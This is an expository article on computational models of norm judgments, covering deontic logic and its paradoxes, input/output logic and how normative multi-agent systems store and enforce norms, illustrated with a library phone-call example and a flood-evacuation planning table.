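# Computational models of norm judgments: how a system decides that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden

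## What a norm judgment is

A norm judgment is the verdict that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden under the norms that apply to it. Examples are "You can't park here" and, when a host says it to a visitor, "guests take their shoes off." Logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to specify what a person or a program must know beforehand, what it must pick up from the situation, and how it uses this information to reach one of the three verdicts. These verdicts are known as the deontic categories, and formal models represent them with symbols called deontic operators.

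Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) begin *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* with an example. A phone rings in a library, and its owner whispers "hold on", walks out, and takes the call outside in a normal voice. They interpret the situation as activating several norms in the owner's mind, including that a person who gets a call should answer it, that a person in a library must not talk on the phone, and that a person in a library may whisper briefly. The whisper is hard to classify because, taken literally, it is talking on the phone in a library, yet it is acceptable and a conversation at the same desk would not be.

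### Norms, preferences and values

Social norms, as Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, report the common understanding, are rules on what is appropriate, permissible or obligatory for the members of a community. That leaves open when a community has such a rule. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, offer a test. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, and it is a norm of a community provided that enough members

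- (i) actually follow it, and
- (ii) demand of one another that they follow it.

"Action" here includes omissions, mental acts and bringing about an outcome. The definition gives no number for "enough", so a program that applies it has to choose one.

Many people take milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of each other, so it is a widespread preference that fails the second condition for a norm. Standing in line to order the coffee meets both conditions, because people do it and expect newcomers to do it too. Both behaviors are regular, so video of the counter might not show which one is a norm.

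Values also differ from norms in that they bear on a much larger class of actions and outcomes, across many contexts. Malle and colleagues give fairness, freedom and dignity as examples. Consideration for others matters both in a library and on a train, whereas "No phone calls in the reading room" forbids a specific action in a specific place.

Psychologists often treat the two conditions as two types of norm. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what other people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what other people approve or disapprove of. In this usage, speaking quietly in a library is a descriptive norm if most people do it, even if nobody demands it. Without that demand, it would meet only one of the two conditions in the definition by Malle and colleagues.

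The definition deliberately leaves out punishment. Violations often bring criticism or worse, but Malle and colleagues point out that a community might follow a norm so well that nobody has ever needed to enforce it, and it would still be a norm. They also separate knowing a norm from complying with it. A person has a representation of a norm if she knows that conditions (i) and (ii) hold. She complies if she also tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A norm judgment requires only the knowledge. The man who shouts into his phone in the reading room may know that this is forbidden, and a program could judge norms correctly with no disposition to obey them.

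The representation should also include the community, since the same act in the same kind of place can be permissible for one group and forbidden for another. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) includes the community in its definition of a norm, and concludes that a stored norm must include at least the community, the type of norm, the action and the context conditions.

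### Strength, prevalence and certainty

Norm strength, prevalence and certainty are different quantities that are easy to confuse. Norm strength is how strongly a community demands that its members follow the norm. English words for it range from "suggested" to "required" and, for prohibitions, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Prevalence is the share of the community that follows the norm. Certainty is how sure the judge, human or machine, is that the norm exists as stated.

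Strength and prevalence tend to rise together, because people mostly do what others insist on. Malle and colleagues describe two exceptions. When a norm is in decline, demand for it sometimes stays strong after many people have stopped complying. A norm that people demand only weakly may also have high compliance if they benefit from following it anyway. Malle and colleagues say that the exact relation between strength and prevalence is unknown.

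Sarathy and colleagues represent the certainty of each norm as an interval between 0 and 1. The interval's position shows how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and its width shows how much evidence is missing. In their worked example, the obligation to be quiet in a library gets 0.9 to 1. A prohibition on talking gets 0.3 to 0.6, which represents mixed and incomplete evidence. An obligation to talk gets 0 to 0.3, which represents fairly strong evidence that no such norm exists. The intervals do not measure how strong a norm is. The permission to read gets 0.8 to 0.95, although library visitors don't have to read.

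Even the technical literature sometimes confuses how widely a norm is followed with how much evidence a model has about it. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal that represents prevalence as a confidence interval around the estimate of a norm's strength. This would represent a norm that half the community ignores in the same way as a norm about which the model has little information. But thousands of observations could make it quite certain that only half of a community follows a norm.

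### Norm judgments and other moral judgments

People treat "that's bad", "that's forbidden", "that's wrong" and "it's your fault" as moral judgments, and experimenters have used versions of each to measure what they assumed was the same thing. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) sorts such judgments into four classes.

Evaluations are judgments that something is good or bad, and they can be about anything, including a noise, a person or an accident. Norm judgments typically concern intentional actions, usually ones that nobody has performed yet, because people use them to warn, advise and teach. Judgments of moral wrongness are judgments that an intentional action violated a moral norm, and they depend partly on the agent's reasons. Blame is directed at a person, for an accident as well as for a deliberate act, and it draws on the most information of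 the four: who caused what, whether on purpose, for what reasons, and whether the person could and should have prevented the outcome.

One of Malle's cases shows how the classes differ. A father hurts his daughter while he plucks sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. The girl's pain is bad, and a general norm forbids hurting a child, but his action is not morally wrong because his reason justifies it. If he did not wash his hands and the foot becomes infected after all, there is still no wrong in Malle's sense, because he never intended the infection. But he deserves some blame, because he could have washed his hands and should have.

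The answer "forbidden", which may look odd beside the other three, depends on describing the act as "hurting a child". Described as "removing a spine", the same act is permissible, perhaps obligatory. People judging wrongness or blame can correct for a harsh description by considering the father's reasons. On Malle's reading of the evidence, people making a norm judgment rarely consider justifications, apart from established permissions such as self-defence, so their answer depends heavily on how the act is described.

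The phone's ring in the library was bad because it disturbed the readers, but it was neither permitted nor forbidden because it was not an intentional action. The readers may still blame the owner, who could have silenced the phone at the door. If the library has a norm about silencing phones, it applies to what the owner did or failed to do before the phone rang.

It is less clear how sharply people separate the classes. Malle describes a 2015 experiment in which he and his colleagues used the trolley dilemma, where a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it onto another track, where it will kill one. Some participants were asked whether switching was permissible, and 65% said it was. Others were asked whether it was morally wrong, and 49% said it was, though only about 35% should have if "morally wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Participants explained permissibility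 mostly by good or bad consequences, and wrongness more by norms and mental states.

Other researchers found no such gap. In a study by O'Hara and colleagues, which Malle cites as evidence against his own view, ratings of "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were similar. He replies that these studies asked about actions already performed, which may have led participants to read the permissibility question as a wrongness question, and that they used rating scales for judgments people normally make as yes or no. The reply is plausible, but it also weakens his own result. In the trolley experiment, the participants who judged wrongness had been told what the protagonist decided, so the timing of the question may have varied along with its wording. Malle calls for a study that varies the two independently. Until someone runs it, the case for a separate class depends more on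 what the judgments are about than on the percentages.

Ordinary usage suggests that people see badness as a matter of degree but mostly sort actions into allowed and not allowed. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases of degree, such as "pretty bad", than in categorical use. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio of degree to categorical uses was between 0.2 and 1.5. A model of norm judgment should therefore output a category, even though the norms behind the judgment vary in strength.

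### From conduct to verdict

Much of the formal machinery for norms comes from research on normative multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act independently and interact, like traders in an electronic marketplace. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) call such a system normative when it explicitly represents norms, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far agents may change them. Agents must be able to break the norms, partly because designers who rule out every violation cannot specify what should happen after one. In *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) add that norms are general directives and cannot cover all cases, so an agent sometimes does better to break one. For example, a library that jams phone signals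 to enforce a ban on calls also blocks an emergency call from a hospital.

Such agents use norms to choose their own actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people use the norms they have adopted both to guide behaviour and to assess it. Models of the second use are rarer. *Computational Approaches to Morality*, a handbook chapter by Bello and Malle (2023), attributes this partly to the other capacities that moral judgments depend on, such as causal and counterfactual reasoning and an understanding of other minds. Norm judgments should be among the easier moral judgments to model, since in Malle's scheme their main input is just the action. A system must still work out what the action is and which norms to compare it with. The whole process has six steps.

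| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the conduct | What an observer saw and heard, or a written account of it | One or more action descriptions |
| Recognise the context | Place, time, event, roles, people present | The context, or the features of it that matter to norms |
| Activate norms | The context and the community's stored norms | The norms that apply here |
| Match conduct to norm | The action descriptions and the activated norms | The norms that cover this conduct |
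| Weigh | The matching norms, their strengths and any exceptions | The norm or norms that prevail |
| Give a verdict | The prevailing norms | Obligatory, permissible or forbidden |

The steps are listed in this order for convenience, but they need not happen in it. For instance, Malle and colleagues suggest that a few norms activated by salient objects could help an agent work out which context it is in, so the second and third steps would influence each other.

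In the library, the owner of the phone moved their lips, whispered two words, answered a call, spoke into a phone and slightly disturbed the person at the next table. These all describe the same few seconds, and there are other descriptions. The context includes both the library with readers in it and the incoming call, since the norm about answering has nothing to do with libraries. Together these activate the norms that Sarathy and colleagues name, and probably a general one about being quiet.

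Matching is the difficult step in this scene. "Answering a call" fits the first norm and "whispering briefly" fits the permission, but it is unclear whether the conduct also counts as "talking on the phone" in the prohibition's sense. If a model finds no match with the prohibition, nothing forbids the whisper, little weighing is needed, and the verdict is "permissible". If it does find a match, a prohibition and a permission cover the same two words, and the model needs a reason to give the permission priority, perhaps by treating a brief whisper as an exception to the ban on phone talk. The verdict is the same in both cases, so it does not show how the model reached it.

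Small changes to the scene show how the steps differ. If the owner stays at the desk and whispers for ten minutes, "briefly" no longer fits, so the permission fails at the matching step and the ban on phone talk remains. If the owner is out on the pavement, the prohibition is never activated, and the owner may talk in a normal voice. If a reader quietly does a crossword, the model may have no stored norm that mentions crosswords. It then needs a default, which is either to treat everything that no norm forbids as permissible or to return no verdict.

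## The logic of obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic deals with the last stage of this process, studying what follows once the action and the norms are given. For example, if the owner of the phone ought to leave the reading room, does it follow that they may leave, or that they ought to either leave or shout? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers compared obligation with necessity at least as early as the tenth century. The modern field grew out of work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951.

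### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds one symbol, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If p stands for "the owner leaves", O(p) reads "it is obligatory that the owner leaves". With ¬ for "not", the other two operators follow by definition:

- F(p) = O(¬p). Something is forbidden if its absence is obligatory.
- P(p) = ¬O(¬p). Something is permissible if its absence is not obligatory, in other words if it is not forbidden.

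"Permissible" in this sense includes everything obligatory, since someone who must leave may also leave. Actions that are neither obligatory nor forbidden are called "optional", so SDL's three non-overlapping classes are obligatory, optional and forbidden. A person who has to choose between "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" probably uses "permissible" to mean optional, so anyone comparing a program's verdicts with people's answers should check which sense applies to each. Optional actions are not necessarily indifferent, since attending a faculty meeting, for example, may be optional and still matter.

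With → for "if … then", SDL has two axioms and one rule of its own:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its if-part is obligatory, its then-part is obligatory too.
- **D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is O(p).

The logic of necessity usually has a further axiom, that whatever is necessary is true. SDL omits the corresponding axiom, that whatever is obligatory is true, because people violate obligations. Necessitation looks odd, since it makes it obligatory that the owner either leaves or does not leave. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits, and it is kept mainly because it makes SDL a well-studied type of modal logic.

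The usual semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in the original world is true. O(p) is true if p holds in all of these ideal worlds, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. Every world must have at least one ideal world. Otherwise every sentence would trivially hold in all of them, and everything would be both obligatory and forbidden, which D rules out.

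Suppose the owner takes the call at the desk in the actual world, and there are just two ideal worlds. In one, the owner whispers "hold on" and goes outside to take the call. In the other, the owner goes outside without speaking and answers there. The owner leaves in both, so leaving is obligatory. Talking at the desk happens in neither, so it is forbidden. Whispering happens in only one, so it is optional.

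This gives the right verdicts only because the example supplied the right ideal worlds. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) point out that traditional deontic logic does not explicitly represent norms, only the obligations and permissions that result from them. The model in the example therefore leaves out the notice on the library wall.

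### Weak and strong permission

By the definition of P, the reader may do the crossword if no norm forbids crosswords. This is weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. An action has strong permission if some norm permits it, as when a library rule allows readers to whisper briefly.

SDL cannot express the difference. It also cannot represent a gap, where the authorities have not decided a matter, because in SDL it is a theorem that everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of websites storing people's search data before any law covered the practice. One remedy is to add an operator meaning "according to this normative system". One can then deny, without contradiction, that the library's rules make crosswords obligatory, optional or forbidden.

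The two kinds of permission behave differently when someone adds a norm. If whispering is only weakly permitted, a new ban ends the permission, but if the university's regulations explicitly permit it, a floor supervisor's ban contradicts them. Pigozzi and van der Torre credit Eugenio Bulygin with observing that systems with several authorities need explicit permissions, because a permission from a higher authority stops a lower one from prohibiting the same thing.

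### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed a strange inference about obligations. If someone ought to mail a letter, it seems to follow that they ought to mail it or burn it. The same derivation works in the library, with ∨ for "or":

1. leave → (leave ∨ shout) is a theorem, because "A or B" follows from "A".
2. By necessitation, O(leave → (leave ∨ shout)).
3. By K, O(leave) → O(leave ∨ shout).
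4. The owner ought to leave, so the owner ought to leave or shout.

An owner who stays at the desk and shouts into the phone has fulfilled the obligation in line 4. Some logicians regard the paradox as an elementary confusion. Others explain it by how people talk, since nobody who knows that the owner must leave would say only that the owner must leave or shout. These replies seem right, since the shouting owner still violates O(leave). But a program that gives credit for each fulfilled obligation would still give the owner credit for line 4.

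Steps 1 to 3 work for any p and q where q follows from p. This principle is called inheritance, and rejecting it blocks the paradox. But inheritance also supports inferences a norm system needs. If noise is forbidden and shouting is noise, then shouting is forbidden, because "no shouting" follows from "no noise". *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) uses inheritance to apply a norm against yelling in a library to yelling loudly, and inheritance is central to how its system detects conflicts between norms.

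Inheritance has another unwelcome result. Suppose the owner ought to apologise to a reader they have disturbed. If we write this as O(disturb ∧ apologise), where ∧ means "and", inheritance implies O(disturb), which says that the owner ought to have disturbed the reader. This is a version of Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help a robbery victim implies that the robbery ought to happen. Some defenders of inheritance reply that the obligation is conditional, meaning that the owner ought to apologise if they have disturbed someone. But SDL also handles conditional obligations badly.

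Permission has a related problem. "You may whisper or send a text" normally means that the listener may do either, so P(p ∨ q) ought to imply both P(p) and P(q). This inference is not valid in SDL, and adding it would make every action permissible as soon as one was. By inheritance, permission to whisper implies permission to whisper or shout, and the new principle would then imply permission to shout. The same argument works for any action in place of shouting.

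### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known argument against SDL in 1963. His example concerned a man who ought to help his neighbours. These four sentences about the library have the same structure:

1. The owner ought to leave.
2. It ought to be that if the owner leaves, they tell the caller to hold on.
3. If the owner does not leave, they ought not to tell the caller to hold on.
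4. The owner does not leave.

Sentence 3 is reasonable because an owner who isn't going anywhere would keep the caller waiting for nothing, and disturb the readers as well. All four sentences could be true together, and none follows from the others. But the most direct translation into SDL is inconsistent:

1. O(leave)
2. O(leave → hold)
3. ¬leave → O(¬hold)
4. ¬leave
5. O(leave) → O(hold), from 2 by K
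6. O(hold), from 1 and 5
7. O(¬hold), from 3 and 4
8. ¬O(¬hold), from 6 by D, which contradicts 7

The translation treats the two conditionals differently, with O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Making them uniform removes the contradiction but makes one of the library's norms redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬leave → ¬hold), it already follows from line 1, because "the owner leaves" entails "if the owner does not leave, then anything", and by inheritance whatever an obligatory proposition entails is also obligatory. O(¬leave → shout) follows by the same reasoning. If line 2 instead becomes leave → O(hold), it follows from line 4, because propositional logic counts a conditional as true whenever its if-part is false.

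Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which Van der Torre and Tan define as an obligation that is in force only if someone has violated another obligation. These are common outside philosophy, since rules about apologies, repairs and penalties often have this form. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that they also occur in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

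An even simpler library norm, "Don't talk on the phone here, but if you do, talk quietly," also leads to a contradiction in SDL. Once the phone's owner talks, SDL derives O(talk ∧ quiet). By inheritance this implies O(talk), which contradicts the ban. James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer has the same structure. The murderer ought not to kill but, if he kills, ought to do it gently.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by whether they change the operator, the conditional, the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. Assigning times to duties may help when the duties arise in sequence. The owner, for example, might first have a duty to say "hold on" and leave, and later, having stayed, a duty to keep quiet. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite a version by Prakken and Sergot in which nothing needs to happen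 in sequence. There ought to be no dog at a cottage, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog and no sign if there isn't, and there is a dog. Assigning times does not resolve this version, so the conditional itself needs a better representation.

### Three ways to write a conditional norm

The simplest way to formalize a conditional obligation is as a **material conditional**, C → O(A), using the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic. This allows factual detachment, which means that if C is true, A is obligatory. From "the owner does not leave" and ¬leave → O(¬hold), it follows that the owner ought not to say "hold on", which is the right advice for someone who stays at the desk.

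The material conditional fails for the norm whose condition is false. Because the owner does not leave, leave → O(hold) is true, but so is leave → O(shout). Putting "necessarily" in front of each conditional fixes this, since a false if-part alone no longer makes it true. The four sentences are then consistent and none is redundant, but they still imply both O(leave) and O(¬hold). In every ideal world, therefore, the owner leaves without telling the caller to hold on, which sentence 2 was meant to exclude.

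A material conditional also remains true when more conditions are added to its if-part. If everyone whose phone rings is obliged to leave, then so is someone whose phone rings and who cannot walk. A norm in this form therefore allows only the exceptions that its author lists.

**A two-place operator.** Dyadic deontic logic writes the norm as O(A | C), "A is obligatory given C", and treats it as a single unit. In a semantics that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, worlds are not just ideal or non-ideal but ranked from better to worse. O(A | C) is true if A holds in all the best worlds where C holds. An unconditional obligation is an obligation given something trivially true, so it depends on the best worlds overall. For the library, this ranking works:

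1. The owner leaves and says "hold on".
2. The owner leaves without saying it.
3. The owner stays and does not say it.
4. The owner stays and says it.

The owner leaves in the best world overall. The best world where the owner leaves includes "hold on", and the best world where the owner stays does not. All three norms are therefore true, without contradiction or redundancy. Adding a condition can change the verdict, because the best worlds where the phone rings may differ from the best worlds where it rings and the owner cannot walk.

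The drawback is that the fact in sentence 4 has almost no effect. The ranking supports deontic detachment, so if the owner ought to leave, and ought to say "hold on" given that they leave, then they ought to say "hold on". This conclusion still holds after the owner has stayed. But O(¬hold | ¬leave) together with ¬leave does not yield O(¬hold). Allowing both kinds of inference without restriction would bring back Chisholm's contradiction, so logicians have had to choose between them.

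Those who favour deontic detachment have a good argument in Forrester's case. The mere fact that a man is going to kill his mother should not give him a duty to kill her gently, since he can still avoid killing her. Many therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled. The duty not to say "hold on" then applies if the door is locked and the owner can't leave, but not if the owner is just unwilling to get up. This seems right for advice, but a program would need information about what the owner can still change, which the ranking of worlds does not include.

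Both notations treat a norm as something true or false, which raises a problem called Jørgensen's dilemma. Inference seems to require premises that can be true, and an order such as "Leave the room!" is neither true nor false, yet people draw conclusions from orders. A common response is to distinguish a norm from a report that the norm exists. A traffic warden who tells a driver "You may park here for an hour" can create a permission by saying it. A passer-by who says the same words is reporting a permission, and the report can be true or false.

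Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, builds on this separation. A norm is a pair (C, A), a rule that takes a condition as input and gives an obligation as output. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Apply every rule whose condition is among the results.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the outputs.

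The statement "A is obligatory" is true if A is in the final set. The rules themselves have no truth value. Pigozzi and van der Torre also describe stronger versions. One allows reasoning by cases: if the reading room and the map room both require silence, an owner in either room must be silent, even if the program has no information about which one. Another feeds outputs back in as inputs, which amounts to deontic detachment.

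For the Chisholm sentences, the rules are (anything, leave), (leave, hold) and (¬leave, ¬hold), and the fact is ¬leave. The simplest version outputs "leave" and "do not say 'hold on'", so the owner is again obliged to leave in silence. The version that reuses outputs does worse, because it adds "leave" to the input, which contradicts the fact and makes everything obligatory.

The solution is to constrain the logic to the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, and to keep only the obligations that all of these sets produce. Any set containing (anything, leave) outputs "leave", which conflicts with the fact that the owner stayed. That leaves one largest set, made up of the other two rules. It outputs "do not say 'hold on'", which is the right advice for an owner who is going to stay.

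But the output no longer includes the obligation to leave, so it doesn't show that the owner did anything wrong. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. A program could detect the violation by also running the rules without the constraint and comparing that output with the facts. The constraint also treats the owner's staying as fixed, so the advice comes too early if the owner could still leave.

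| Inference | C → O(A) | O(A given C) | Input/output logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner stays, so they ought not to say "hold on" | Allowed | Blocked, unless staying is settled | Allowed |
| The owner ought to leave, so they ought to say "hold on" | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked in the simplest version, allowed if outputs become inputs and no fact interferes |
| A norm for ringing phones also covers an owner who cannot walk | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed, unless the constraint removes the rule |
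| The owner ought to leave, so they ought to leave or shout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The owner has stayed but still ought to have left | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked by the constraint |

Ross's inference remains valid in all three, since each closes obligations under logical consequence. Input/output logic is better suited to strong permission because it can keep permissive rules in a separate set. Suppose one of these rules lets anyone whose phone rings whisper briefly. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a "dynamic" permission, which protects an action if forbidding it would stop someone from using an explicit permission. Banning readers with overdue books from whispering would do that, since their phones ring too. The dynamic permission therefore protects these readers, although no rule mentions them.

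Weak permission is less satisfactory. If the only rule is that people who take a call must leave, and no phone has rung yet, the simplest version outputs no substantive obligations. "Taking a call and staying" then counts as permitted, because no obligation in the output rules it out.

Treating norms as rules also makes some ordinary sentences hard to express. An obligation is an output, so it is unclear how to embed it in another statement, as in "the readers believe that silence is obligatory". Pigozzi and van der Torre cite a legal example from Guido Governatori, in which collecting medical information is permitted provided that collecting personal information is permitted. The condition is itself a permission rather than a fact about the world.

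None of the three approaches has replaced the others. LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules that computers can process, leaves the meaning of its deontic operators open so that users can choose a logic, as *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (2022) explains. For the library, input/output logic seems the most useful because it keeps the norms separate from the verdicts and accounts for what the owner has done, but it still needs a separate record of violations.

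### Whose norm it is, and how strong

The basic forms of the three notations don't specify who has to comply. O(the room is quiet) could be a duty of the owner, the librarian or nobody in particular. Some logicians add an operator for "this person brings it about that". It distinguishes a duty not to make the room noisy from a stronger duty to ensure that it is quiet, which might include silencing other readers. The librarian may have the stronger duty while the owner has only the weaker one.

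Defining what an agent ought to do as what the agent does in ideal worlds can give bad advice. In John Horty's example, a person has five dollars and can either keep it or gamble it, which will leave them with ten dollars or nothing. The best possible outcome is that they gamble and win, so by this definition they ought to gamble. But this doesn't show that gambling is the right choice, because the odds are unknown. Horty avoids the problem by ranking actions by all their possible outcomes instead of ranking single outcomes.

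Leaving out the person also makes deontic detachment unsafe. In an example that Makinson attributes to Sven Ove Hansson, John owes Peter $1000 and ought to pay him. If John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. Chaining the two norms gives Peter a duty to write a receipt before he has received any money. Chaining is reasonable when the same person has both duties, as with leaving and saying "hold on", but Peter can't assume that John will pay.

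The notations also leave out the community that holds the norm, but an index can record it. Olson attaches a name to each operator, so that one formula can represent Taylor's belief that wearing a robe at work is optional without attributing that belief to anyone else. Indexed formulas can represent the disagreement between the readers and the owner about whispering without contradiction, but they don't help a program find out what either side believes.

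Standard deontic logic (SDL) also does not represent how strong a norm is. Its prohibition operator, F, covers both what library readers frown upon and what the library forbids. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but SDL makes it a contradiction by translating "can skip" as "not obligatory to attend" and "ought to attend" as "obligatory to attend". The two-place operator relies on a ranking of worlds, but this ranking does not record how strongly a community demands compliance with each norm.

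Without strengths, SDL also has no way to settle a conflict. Suppose the owner ought to answer the call, answering means talking on the phone, and talking on the phone is forbidden. Then O(talk) and O(¬talk) both hold, which D rules out. Dropping D does not help, because inheritance and K then make everything that follows from the contradiction obligatory, and every action follows from it, including shouting. Input/output logic avoids this by looking for consistent sets of rules, and a priority order among the rules can select the preferred set. Such an order could put a call from a hospital ahead of the ban on phone talk, but it would not show whether the readers regard an ordinary call as a nuisance or as grounds for removing the owner from the library.

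## How multi-agent systems store norms and check them

The separate record of violations that input/output logic lacks is ordinary bookkeeping in a normative multi-agent system. While the system runs, it stores each norm as a data record, keeps a list of the norms in force, and notes when an agent fulfils or breaks one. A ban on phone conversations in the reading room might look like this:

| Field | Content |
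|---|---|
| Deontic category | Forbidden |
| Addressee | The owner of the phone |
| Activation condition | The phone rings in the reading room |
| Target | The owner is in a phone conversation |
| Expiry | The owner is outside |
| Sanction | The owner may not borrow books for a week |

Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a format like this in Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). Their format has four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition with its target, a deadline, and a sanction. In this format, the phone ban is (rings, F(conversation), outside, suspended). The table also lists an addressee, which other formats include.

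### From activation to sanction

In the library, the record works as follows:

1. The phone rings in the reading room. The condition is now true, so the norm comes into force for this owner.
2. The owner answers and whispers "hold on". The ringing has stopped, but the norm stays in force. Nothing else changes, provided that the system does not classify the whisper as a conversation.
3. If the owner walks out, the expiry condition comes true before any conversation has taken place, and the owner has obeyed the norm. If the owner starts talking at the desk, the target comes true first. The owner has then violated the norm, and the sanction takes effect at that moment.
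4. The norm lapses, unless its condition is true again.

An agent under the obligation "be outside within a minute of the ring" obeys it by getting outside in time and violates it if it is still inside when the minute ends.

To detect a violation, the system needs to know about past events as well as the current state of the room. If the owner is talking inside, it has to know whether the phone rang earlier and whether the owner has been outside since. Alechina, Dastani and Logan express this test in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "previously" and "since" to propositional logic. The test refers only to the present and the past, so a system can apply it as events happen.

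The phone ban has two mistakes that are easy to miss. A reader who dials out from the desk never activates it, because no phone rang. A phone's owner who talks at the desk violates the ban in the first second, but the ban then lapses, so the next half hour of conversation breaks no norm. Changing the condition to "a call is open in the reading room" fixes both mistakes, but the system then registers a new violation at every time step. Whoever writes the record has to decide whether a long call is one offence or many, because the notice on the wall probably doesn't specify this.

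The sanction can also be a separate rule. In one of the survey's examples, one rule makes a late library book a violation, and a second rule imposes a fine for that violation. The response to a violation can also be a further obligation. For example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days. If they don't, they must pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days, and if they miss that deadline too, with 10 percent interest within a month. This chain of contrary-to-duty obligations avoids the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox because each obligation comes into force only after the previous one has been violated.

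### Preventing violations or responding to them

The phone ban needs a sanction only because people can break it. The alternative is regimentation, which makes violations impossible. A designer can build the norm into the agents' own decision-making, so they never choose a forbidden action. Or a program outside the agents can intercept their actions, for example by refusing to deliver a forbidden message or undoing its effects.

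Both approaches exist in working software. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions, only regiments its norms, which govern communication, so agents cannot violate them. S-MOISE+, which manages organisations of agents, also blocks violations. The programming language 2OPL supports both approaches. In each cycle, its interpreter monitors the agents' actions, works out their effects, and then applies the norms and any sanctions.

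Sanctioning leaves agents more freedom, but it works only if the system can observe the violation. Regimentation suits prohibitions much better than obligations. For example, a jammer can stop a phone's owner from talking on it, but it can't make the owner leave the room.

Some researchers go further and argue that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, attribute this argument to Jones and Sergot and to Governatori. An agent in a regimented system can only comply or stay out, so the rules resemble those of a game such as chess, in which a rook cannot move diagonally.

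Whether the argument succeeds depends on how a norm is defined. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, an instruction is a norm only if a community follows it and demands that others follow it. Readers could demand silence of each other even in a room where a jammer blocks their phones, so an unbreakable rule can still coincide with a norm. But the silence is not evidence of a norm, because the jammer would produce it even if no reader cared. In a fully regimented system, an action is permitted exactly when it is possible, so a separate norm judgment would add nothing.

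Bench-Capon and Modgil rely more on the practical point, which Boella and colleagues also make, that norms cannot cover every case, so an agent sometimes does better to break one. They therefore want agents to reason about the values a norm serves. This seems right for agents that act in the world, but it requires an agent to represent a norm separately from its own compliance with it.

### How an agent plans with norms

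A common design for such agents is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires that it might pursue, and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. It usually selects plans from a library written by its programmer. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues add norms to this design in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015) and call the result ν-BDI.

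In some multi-agent systems, norms exist in two forms. An abstract norm is a general rule with variables, such as "it is forbidden to evacuate people into area Y while Y is unsafe". When an agent comes to believe that area 2 is unsafe, it creates a specific norm, "it is forbidden to evacuate people into area 2", with its own identifier. It deletes this norm when area 2 becomes safe again.

Alechina and colleagues mention an earlier formal language, CL, in which it is easy to require that someone who borrows a book eventually returns a book, but much harder to require that someone who borrows several books returns each of them. If each loan has its own norm with its own identifier, the system can mark each norm as fulfilled or violated separately.

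Before the agent commits to a plan, it checks the plan in three steps:

1. It fills in the plan's variables in every way that its beliefs allow.
2. It simulates each version action by action, updating its beliefs and the list of specific norms after every action.
3. It records which obligations the version fulfils and which prohibitions it violates, and favours versions that comply.

The example in the paper is a flood. Area 1 is at high risk, areas 2 to 5 are not, and the plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. The prohibition on evacuating into unsafe areas applies. So does an obligation that the services come from nearby, which here means from area 2, 3 or 4. The agent's beliefs allow six versions of the plan, and the paper's definitions give these results:

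| Evacuate to | Send services from | Prohibition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violates | Fulfils |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violates | Fulfils |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violates | Does not fulfil |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Complies | Fulfils |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Complies | Does not fulfil |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Complies | Does not fulfil |

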